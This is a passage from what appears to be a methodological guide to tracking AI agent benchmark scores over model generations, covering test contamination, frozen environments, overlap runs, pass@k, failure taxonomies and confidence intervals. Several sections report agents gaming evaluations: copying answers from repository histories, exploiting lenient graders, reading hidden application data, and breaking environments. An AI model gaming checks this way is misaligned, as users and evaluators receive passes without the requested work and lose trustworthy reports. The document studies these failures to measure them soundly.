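One reason was that many of the tests were flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. Most of these had tests that required a detail missing from the problem's description, such as a particular function name, or that checked for features the description didn't include. A model that hadn't seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%,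 and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The other reason was that models had seen the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6 points on the full set. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software it was repairing, had added that setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced exact details of some problems or their official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

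These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this affected their scores. The best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, so exposure could account for a good part of the rise. Exposure is a particular problem when comparing generations because newer models train on more recent data, so they are more likely to have seen the tasks and can score higher for that reason alone.

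OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, some because their tests were so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. The company withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the answers from the projects' recorded histories. They could do this during the run, without remembering anything from training.

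OSWorld's answer files are public too. Epoch AI points out that an agent could find and download the one it needs, but knows of no agent that has done so.

### Freezing the test

Before testing the first model, the evaluator should save a copy of everything that affects a score:

- **The machine.** Save the virtual machine with its applications, fonts and files, and turn off automatic updates. Record the processor and memory, including both the amount each task is guaranteed and the amount at which the system stops it. If a task mentions "next weekend", fix the machine's clock as well.
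- **The web pages.** Save copies and have the agent use those. A saved copy may not respond to a search that nobody recorded, so tasks that need a working website are better left out of a long series.
- **The grader.** Keep the grading program together with the files it needs. XLANG Lab stored its files on Google Drive, which blocked all downloads when too many people used them, and had to move them elsewhere.
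- **The scaffold.** Keep the code, the prompt, the list of tools, and the limits on steps and time.

A trial run should come before any scored runs, because problems often appear only when the whole system is running. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, chose one scaffold for all the models it tested on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the first large runs exposed several faults in the testing software. Such faults are much easier to fix before any scores are recorded, since a later fix could make new scores not comparable with old ones.

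For every run, the evaluator should log the date, the exact model name, the settings, and the versions of the tasks, grader, scaffold and machine. Recording the tasks as "OSWorld, 361 tasks" is not enough, because several sets of tasks fit that description.

Some tasks should stay private. An evaluator with only twenty tasks has little reason to publish any of them. It can describe them in general terms and publish one or two extra examples instead. With a larger benchmark, the evaluator can publish half the tasks and keep the rest private. If a new model gains much more on the public half than on the private half, a likely reason is that the public tasks were in its training data. OpenAI also suggests putting published tasks behind a password and marking them with a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the tasks and remove them from training data. Private tasks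 can leak too, because every run sends the instruction and screenshots to whoever hosts the model, so the evaluator should check whether the developer is allowed to train on them.

Even a frozen test can change over time, for instance when a new model needs a different format for its clicks and the scaffold has to be changed. The simplest protection is to rerun the previous model whenever a new one comes out, in the same week and on the same machines, so that the two are always compared under the same conditions. In the invented example, this takes 20 runs per generation.

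### Linking two versions with overlap runs

When the test has to change, researchers can link the old and new series of scores with an *overlap run*, which means running an old model on the new version of the tasks or a new model on the old version.

Suppose that in the invented example the evaluator had rewritten the instructions for four of the twenty tasks after testing model C. Models A, B and C took the old version and solved 4, 7 and 9 tasks, none of them among those four. Model D took the new version and solved 14 tasks, an apparent gain of five over C, but three of the 14 were rewritten tasks.

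The other sixteen tasks have not changed, so only the four rewritten ones need overlap runs. The evaluator has A, B and C attempt each of them five times with the new instructions, and has D attempt each five times with the old ones. That makes 20 runs per model. C succeeds in 10 of its 20 runs, an average success rate of 50%, so it would solve about two of the four. The others are worked out in the same way:

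| Model (invented) | Solved, of the 16 unchanged tasks | Of the 4, old instructions | Of the 4, new instructions | Total, old version | Total, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The gain from C to D is three tasks on either version of the test. The apparent gain was five because the clearer instructions added two.

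The rewriting raises C's and D's scores by two tasks but barely changes A's, because A usually fails those four tasks however clearly they are worded. If the evaluator had made overlap runs only with C and added two tasks to every old score, A would have got 6 instead of 4.2. The gain from A to D on the new version would then have appeared to be 8 tasks instead of 9.8. Overlap runs should therefore include the oldest and newest models. If there is money to run only one old model, it should be the one closest in ability to the new model, and the evaluator should not use its results to adjust the scores of much weaker models.

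With one run at each of the four tasks, luck could typically shift a model's total by up to one task, half of the effect the evaluator is trying to measure. Five runs at each task reduce that typical shift to less than half a task.

If the change affects every task, as a new scaffold or faster machine does, the overlap runs have to cover all twenty tasks. An evaluator can't use a correction calculated from someone else's agents, because the effect varies from agent to agent. In the published OSWorld scores, the changes between versions ranged from −0.7 to +7.9 points, so an agent that scores 60% on the revised tasks might have scored from about 52% to 61% on the original ones.

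Some changes are too large to bridge this way. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes the successor to OSWorld as a separate, harder benchmark. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it grades them on many checkpoints. None of its tasks has an older version to compare with, so the evaluator has to start a new series.

### When an old model is no longer available

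Developers eventually stop serving old models, after which the evaluator cannot run them on a new version of the test. The evaluator can still run the new model on the old version if that version is in the archive. In the example, D's 20 runs with the old instructions are enough to compare all four models on the old version, even if A, B and C are no longer available.

If the old version no longer works, for instance because it relied on a website that has closed, the evaluator can compare two models using one released between them. Suppose A is no longer available, but C took the old version and can still take the new one. If C solved 5 more tasks than A on the old version, and D solves 3 more than C on the new one, the estimated gain from A to D is 5 + 3 = 8 tasks. This is less reliable than testing A and D on the same version, because luck affects both steps and the two gains are measured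 on slightly different tests.

A downloadable model is a useful reference here because its developer can't withdraw it from an evaluator who has kept a copy. But it must be strong enough to succeed at some of the changed tasks. The score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is downloadable, changed by only half a point between the two versions of OSWorld, while GTA1's rose by almost eight points. An evaluator who tested only UI-TARS-1.5-7B would have wrongly concluded that the revision barely affected scores.

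When a developer announces a model's retirement date, the evaluator should run the model a few extra times on every task before that date and store the results. If nothing can link the two versions of the test, the chart should show two separate series with a gap between them.

### Correcting known errors

One objection to freezing a test is that its known errors stay in. If a grader rejects correct work, every further run of that task wastes money and gives a false result. Most evaluators will eventually face this problem. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its first release and still collected about 300 reports of problems.

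The evaluator should correct the errors in a way that keeps the old scores usable. If only the grader was wrong, the evaluator can apply the corrected grader to the stored results of every model, old and new, without any new runs. In the double-spacing task, for example, this requires only the saved document. The evaluator should keep the final state of the machine after each run, because OSWorld's graders inspect files and settings, which a screen recording may not capture. Xie and colleagues publish the recorded runs behind their verified results, so other people can check them.

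Rescoring doesn't work if the instruction was wrong, because the agent might have acted differently with a better one. Those tasks need overlap runs.

The evaluator should also look for both wrong passes and wrong failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, which is an efficient way to find graders that reject good work but will miss many that accept bad work. Checking a random sample of both passes and failures, without knowing which model produced them, keeps the evaluator from making only the repairs that raise scores.

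Finally, the evaluator should publish results for both the original and corrected tests and list every task that changed. In the invented example, the scores for models A to D are 4, 7, 9 and 12 tasks on the original test and 4.2, 8, 11 and 14 on the corrected one. Readers can then see that the corrections raise D's gain over A from 8 tasks to 9.8 and leave its gain over C at 3. An evaluator who can't do the extra runs can still report results for only the sixteen unchanged tasks, of which the models solved 4, 7, 9 and 11.

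## Scoring runs and describing failure

Even when the tasks are fixed, the evaluator has to decide what counts as success. An agent may complete nine-tenths of a task, succeed on one run and fail on the next, or pass the grader without doing the work. The rule for handling these cases can change a score by more than a new model does. A success rate also doesn't show why runs failed, so the evaluator needs to record the reasons separately.

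### Full success and partial credit

An evaluator who scores by *full success* counts a run only if it meets every requirement of the task. With *partial credit*, a run earns a mark between 0 and 1 for the parts it got right. If the marks on *n* tasks are q₁ to qₙ,

partial score = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

full-completion rate = (number of tasks with a mark of exactly 1) / n.

The partial score can never be the lower of the two, and on long tasks it is often much higher.

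OSWorld 2.0, the longer and harder successor to OSWorld, reports both pass-or-fail and partial-credit scores. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and responding to a new email that changes the claim partway through. The grader compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and one that misses only the last check.

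The lab's results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps, were:

| Model | Actions allowed per step | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% |

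Three other models, MiniMax M3, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, completed fewer than 5% of the tasks and had partial scores of about 22%. Developers have released stronger models since June, including Claude Opus 5, so the table is a better guide to the gap between the two measures than to what agents can do now.

Full completion and partial score can rank models differently. When both could take several actions per step, Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score. The two measures also show different amounts of progress from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. With one action per step, Opus 4.8 completed five more tasks, a gain of 4.6 points, while its partial score rose by only 0.2. With several actions per step, full completion rose by 2.4 points and partial score by 5.9.

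Full-completion rates and partial scores should therefore not be plotted on the same line. A line from Opus 4.7's full-completion rate to Opus 4.8's partial score would rise from 18.2% to 54.8%, mostly because the measure changed. Epoch AI avoids this by charting only full completion and keeping partial scores in a separate column of its data.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between partial scores and full completion. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 95%, its partial score averages 95%, but it completes the whole task only 25% of the time. Raising the probability to 98% adds 3 points to the partial score and brings full completion to 58%. Raising it from 50% to 70% adds 20 points to the partial score and almost nothing to full completion. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one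 early mistake can spoil several, so the actual gap is smaller. But an improvement can still look large on one measure and negligible on the other.

Partial credit is useful when models complete hardly any tasks, because their full completion rates will be nearly the same. But someone has to decide how much each checkpoint is worth, and the user may not agree. An expense claim with the wrong amount could pass most of its checkpoints and still be useless. For office work, full completion is usually the better main measure. The evaluator should choose it before the first run and chart any partial scores separately.

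Even two scores of the same kind may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on 82 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, from a release dated 8 August, and gives a zero to one task that failed to set up. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks from the June release, but its agent can run shell commands, unlike most of the official agents. It also uses the same Qwen model as the agent, as the simulated user that answers the agent's questions, and as the judge for checkpoints that need judgement. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and simulated user for every model it tested. Judged checkpoints make up about 12% of the total score, so a lenient judge could raise a partial score by several points.

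### Scoring several attempts at one task

If an agent attempts a task several times, the evaluator can report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* succeed. For a single run, both equal the ordinary success rate.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone checks the work. A programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works cares about pass@5. A company whose agent sends out invoices every week without anyone checking them cares about pass^k.

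Suppose the agent makes *n* runs at a task and *c* of them succeed. The standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

pass^k = choose(c, k) / choose(n, k),

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Both formulas look at every possible group of *k* runs from the *n* that took place. The first finds the share of groups with at least one success, and the second the share with nothing but successes.

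Take a task with 3 successes in 5 runs. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. In three of the pairs both runs succeeded, in one pair both failed, and in the other six the results were mixed. Pass@2 is therefore 9/10 and pass^2 is 3/10. The other values work the same way:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

The counting method's estimates are correct on average. Squaring the 60% success rate instead gives 36% for pass^2, and this method is too high on average because a lucky success rate raises the square more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The counting method can still be well off for a single task. It gives 100% for pass@3 here because two failures can't fill a group of three, but an agent with a true success rate of 60% would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. These errors tend to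 cancel out over many tasks.

The evaluator should compute pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average over the tasks, because the average success rate doesn't determine either one. Suppose two agents both succeed in half their runs. The first always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. The second has a 50% chance of succeeding in each run of every task, so its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

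The value of *k* also has to stay the same across a series. If an older model gets one attempt and a newer model is scored on the best of five, the score will rise even if the models are equally good.

Neither estimate works when *k* is larger than *n*, so the invented example, which has one run per task, gives only a success rate. Extra runs are expensive on long tasks. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per OSWorld 2.0 task in its best configuration, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark, so five passes would cost about $39,000.

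### Repeated runs on OSWorld

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for computer use. They ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task in Agent S3, a newer version of the Agent S2 scaffold. GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) but only about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks. Whether a single run counted each of those tasks as solved would have depended partly on luck.

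They also ran three models three times each. The fourth column below shows what pass^3 would be if each model had the same chance of success on every task.

| Model | Success rate | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three models scored much higher than the values in the last column, so a large part of each success rate comes from tasks the model solves every time. The differences between the models are partly due to scaffolds, since only GPT-5 ran in Agent S3.

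Three identical runs may make an agent look more reliable than it would be in an office. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the environment in two of the three runs, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Evaluators still need repeated runs after turning off random sampling. The same study turned it off for three smaller models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. For both models, the share stayed well below the success rate, so the agents were still inconsistent.

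Unclear instructions cause some failures. To measure this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a language model read each task's grader and rewrite the instruction to state what the grader checked. People then corrected some of the rewrites. With the new instructions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Claude's from 70.2% to 73.1% and Kimi's from 50.8% to 55.5%. Claude's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0.

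Some of that rise probably came from easier tasks. One original instruction was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using his Google Scholar page. The rewritten version lists the six columns to fill and specifies which figures to use, details the grader had always required. But it also gives the address of his profile page, so the agent no longer has to search for it. Success on this task rose from 0% to 100%, but the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

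If a task's grader rejects reasonable readings of the instruction, the task partly measures how well a model predicts which reading the grader accepts. The evaluator should reword such tasks before the series starts.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Those results compare models at one point in time. The main study of change across generations is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

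The agents attempted 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Rabanser and colleagues then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, with simulated faults such as failed tool calls, and with data in different formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

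From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups. The overall reliability score is the average of three of the groups:

- consistency, which covers whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time;
- robustness, or how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when the conditions change;
- predictability, or how well its stated confidence matches its results.

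Safety, the fourth group, has its own score, because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a company's summary of an earlier version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, with 14 models, puts the yearly gains on GAIA at 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, both on scales from 0 to 1. Those rates are rough, because Rabanser and colleagues have since added to the study and corrected a mistake in how an earlier version calculated consistency. Accuracy and reliability are also measured in different units, so the sevenfold difference has no simple meaning.

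The consistency measure can give a misleading picture of progress. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. For the task with 3 successes in 5, it is 0.04, so an agent's consistency falls from 1 to 0.04 when it improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five.

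For example, suppose an older agent always solves 4 of 20 tasks and always fails the other 16. A newer one always solves 10, always fails 5, and succeeds in three of five runs on each of the last 5. The success rate rises from 20% to 65% and pass^5 from 20% to 50%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.76. This may explain part of the slow growth in reliability, since models that improve from a low base go through a stage of solving many tasks only some of the time.

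One reason to use pass^k when tracking generations is that an agent can't score well on it by failing every time. On GAIA, newer models became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at telling which tasks they had got wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent.

There are few independent checks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a large gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model, but it comes from the same group. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a similar gap on OSWorld with other models, but didn't follow one line of models over time. Neither GAIA nor τ-bench has agents operate a desktop, so it remains unclear how fast reliability is improving in computer use.

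### Recording why a run failed

Two models can solve the same number of tasks but fail the others in very different ways. To see the difference, the evaluator has to classify the failures, starting with whether each one was the agent's fault.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 published runs that graders had marked as failures on five benchmarks. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, either because the agent had completed the task or because the task was impossible. On OSWorld-Verified, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. If that share held for an agent that fails 40% of the tasks, its score would be about 7 points too low. However, the OSWorld sample is small, and the review didn't look for false passes, which would make scores too high.

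The evaluator can sort the real failures into six categories:

| Category | Use it when the agent |
|---|---|
| Misread the instruction | pursued the wrong goal or dropped a stated requirement |
| Wrong action | understood the goal but clicked, typed or calculated wrongly, or didn't notice that an action had no effect |
| Gave up | stopped while the task was still achievable |
| Ran out of time | was still making progress when it reached the limit |
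| Broke the environment | damaged the files, programs or machine it was working on |
| Exploited the grader | obtained a pass without doing what the user asked |

In XLANG Lab's runs, one agent clicked where a moving pop-up had been a moment earlier, which is a wrong action. Another had only about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk, which breaks the environment.

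Many runs fit more than one category. An agent on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. If an agent does this until it reaches the step limit, it has run out of time, but more steps wouldn't have helped. Dong and colleagues classify each run by the earliest mistake that made it fail, which here would be a wrong action. The evaluator should follow that rule and separately log how each run ended, which software can do automatically.

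Repeated actions with no effect were the largest cause in their review, at 29.5% of real failures. An evaluator with enough failures to categorize should give these their own category. A program could find many of them by looking for identical actions between identical screenshots, though it would also flag agents that were waiting for a page to load.

The choice of failure category is often a matter of opinion. Dong and colleagues had two AI models from different companies label all 150 runs. The models agreed on whether the failure was real in 92.7% of cases, but they agreed much less often on its cause, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels made a year apart, or by different people, could therefore show a change that didn't happen. When a new model comes out, the evaluator should mix its failures with the previous model's, hide the model names and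 label them all together. This requires keeping the screenshots, because without them each of the labeling models changed its verdict on 12 or 13 runs.

In the invented example, models B and C solved 7 and 9 tasks. Suppose their failures were:

| Category (invented) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the instruction | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong action | 6 | 2 |
| Gave up | 3 | 1 |
| Ran out of time | 1 | 5 |
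| Broke the environment | 0 | 1 |
| Exploited the grader | 0 | 0 |
| **Total failures** | **13** | **11** |

C makes fewer mistakes than B but reaches the step limit more often, which may be lowering its score. The evaluator can test this by rerunning C's five unfinished tasks with a higher limit and reporting the result separately from the main series. The counts are small, so the pattern could still be luck, but it helps the evaluator choose what to test next, which the two total scores do not.

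In OSWorld 2.0, two models with nearly equal scores failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 with one action per step completed 13.9%. Their partial scores were within half a point of each other. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. XLANG Lab saw the same contrast in other tasks. GPT-5.5 tended to change the underlying files and data, while Opus 4.7 tended to work in the visible program but not get everything right. A company that cares about its existing files would have reason to prefer Opus 4.7.

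### Deciding how to count cheating

Runs that exploit the grader need a separate rule, because automatic scoring counts them as successes. In an example from XLANG Lab, a task requires the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the stops along the way, so an agent could submit a driving route and get credit.

Cheating is not always easy to distinguish from a clever shortcut. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, XLANG Lab found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Writing a script to fill in a spreadsheet is a legitimate way to do most office tasks, but reading the answer from data the user could never see usually isn't. The evaluator should write down which methods are allowed and include in the task instruction any restriction a reasonable agent couldn't guess.

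Runs that break the rule can be counted as successes, counted as failures or left out. Suppose three of model D's 14 passes in the invented example came from exploiting the grader. D's success rate is then 70% (14 out of 20) if they count as successes, 55% (11 out of 20) if they count as failures, and 65% (11 out of 17) if they are left out. Model C scored 45%, so D's gain over C is 25, 10 or 20 percentage points, respectively.

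The effect can be far larger on other scales. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. An evaluator who chose a rule after seeing these figures could make progress look much faster or slower.

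Counting cheating as failure is the best default, because the user didn't get what they asked for. This can understate a model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding those runs instead assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. It is better to close the loophole and rerun the task on both the older models and the new one. Until then, the evaluator can report the main score with cheating counted as failure, along with the number of affected runs.

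## How sure one model's score is

In the invented example, model C scores 9 out of 20, or 45%, under the evaluator's counting rules. How far chance could have moved this score depends mostly on the number of tasks, and less on how many times the agent repeats each one.

### One task, several runs

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of success every time it attempts a task, and no run affects another. The number of successes in *n* runs then follows the binomial distribution:

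probability of exactly s successes = choose(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

This assumption is reasonable if the evaluator resets the machine before every run, but less so if all the runs take place while the developer's servers are unusually slow.

The evaluator knows *s* and wants to know *p*. The usual answer is a 95% *confidence interval*, a range from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. With p̂ = s/n, the textbook formula is

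p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

The normal-approximation 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 5 runs is 17% to 103%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 5 successes in 5 runs, the interval has zero width at 100%, which wrongly implies that five runs are enough to prove the agent never fails.

The formula goes wrong because it estimates random variation from the observed success rate, and five successes in five runs show no variation. The interval then includes only 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all five runs 59% of the time, and each time the interval will exclude the true rate. Over all possible results for this agent, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time.

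The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For each possible value of *p*, it works out how much luck to expect at that value, and it keeps the values that could plausibly have produced the observed result. The range that remains is

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the example with a true rate of 90%, the Wilson interval contains that rate 92% of the time.

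| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 9 of 20 | 23% to 67% | 26% to 66% |

The two methods give nearly the same result for a score of 9 out of 20, because the rate is close to 50% and the sample is not tiny. They differ most for tasks that an agent almost always or almost never solves.

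*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several ways to compute a confidence interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which redraws the observed results at random many times to see how much the average moves, also fell below 95%. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% but is wider than necessary.

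After a series of failures, the evaluator often wants only an upper limit. An agent with success rate *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This probability drops to 5% when *p* is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%.

After ten failures in a row, a model's true success rate on a task could still be as high as about 26%, with one-sided 95% confidence. (The 28% in the table is the upper end of a two-sided interval.) After five failures the upper limit is 45%, and it takes 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5%. One or two failed runs are therefore very little evidence that a task is beyond a model's ability.

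### From one task to a whole score

A score is an average over many tasks that differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the score's uncertainty from two sources of variation. Suppose the agent runs each of M tasks N times and succeeds at task *i* with probability pᵢ.

1. The observed success rate on task *i* varies by luck, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N.
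2. The score is the average of M such rates. If the runs are independent, luck in the runs gives the score a variance of W/(N × M), where W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. W is the average variance of a single run.
3. If the tasks are a random sample of a wider kind of work, the sample may also be easier or harder than that work as a whole. This adds B/M, where B is the variance of the true probabilities pᵢ between tasks.
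4. Luck in the runs doesn't depend on luck in the choice of tasks, so the two variances add up:

variance of the score = (B + W/N) / M.

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. If the evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, the variance does not include B and is W/(N × M).

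B and W add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. With one run per task, the variance of the score is therefore μ(1 − μ)/M, the same as for M runs of a single task with success rate μ. The evaluator can thus apply the Wilson formula directly to model C's 9 out of 20, and the resulting interval of 26% to 66% covers both chance variation between runs and the choice of tasks. The same formula gives 8% to 42% for model A, 18% to 57% for model B and 48% to 85% for model D. A single pass through OSWorld's 361 tasks gives a much narrower interval, about 79% to 87% for Claude Opus 5's score of 83.4%.

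To see what extra runs would add, suppose that C's between-task variance B is 0.15. Its success rate of 45% gives μ(1 − μ) = 0.2475, so W is 0.0975. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Plan | Total runs | For tasks of this kind | For these tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 100 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 8.7 | 0 |
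| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Twenty more tasks reduce the uncertainty about office work in general by more than an unlimited number of extra runs at the original twenty.

The assumed value of B is realistic. It makes up 61% of the total variance, a share called the *intraclass correlation*. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues) measured this share for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 on two sets of research questions and found 0.50 to 0.71 on one and 0.30 to 0.77 on the other. At 0.30, five runs per task would reduce C's standard error from 11.1 points to 7.4, but at 0.77 only to 10.1. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 long professional tasks.

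### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

Five runs at each of twenty tasks are not equivalent to 100 independent results. In an example from the discussion of consistency, an agent always solved ten tasks, always failed five, and succeeded in three of five runs at the other five, for a success rate of 65%. Treating its 100 runs as independent would give a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or 4.8 percentage points.

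That is about half of the correct figure for tasks of this kind, which is 9.4 points. The evaluator gets the correct figure by calculating a success rate for each task and dividing the standard deviation of the twenty rates by √20. This method doesn't require separate estimates of B and W, and it also works for partial credit.

For these twenty tasks alone, the standard error is 2.7 points, so 4.8 is wrong for either purpose. The 2.7 comes from adding up p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1) over the tasks, taking the square root, and dividing by the number of tasks.

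Pooling runs from different tasks understates the standard error, and does so more as the number of runs grows. Milletarì and Kundu simulated twenty runs of each of twenty tasks and got a standard error of 7.3 points when they kept the tasks separate, but only 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 runs.

This uncertainty can also be expressed as an *effective number* of runs. At a success rate of 65%, about 26 runs on 26 different tasks would give the same standard error of 9.4 points. The 100 runs therefore measure success on tasks of this kind about as precisely as those 26 would. Using 26 as *n* in the Wilson formula gives an interval of roughly 46% to 80%.

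### Whether to pay for tasks or for runs

If the score only has to cover a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator should spend the whole budget on runs. If it has to cover a wider kind of work, the formula becomes B/M + W/(total runs). More runs reduce the second term, whether they repeat a task or try a new one, but only more tasks reduce the first. If more tasks are available at no extra cost, the evaluator should use as many as possible and run each one once. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly advise repeating runs only after the task set is as large as it can be.

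New tasks usually do cost something, though. For a given budget, the variance is smallest when

runs per task = √( (W/B) × (cost of making a task / cost of running it once) ).

Suppose that making a task costs as much as 25 runs. With C's values of W and B, the best number of runs per task is √(0.65 × 25), or about four. An evaluator who tracks four models makes each task once but runs it on every model, so each repetition costs four runs instead of one. The best number then falls to about two runs per model on each task. Tracking more models strengthens the case for making more tasks and repeating each one less.

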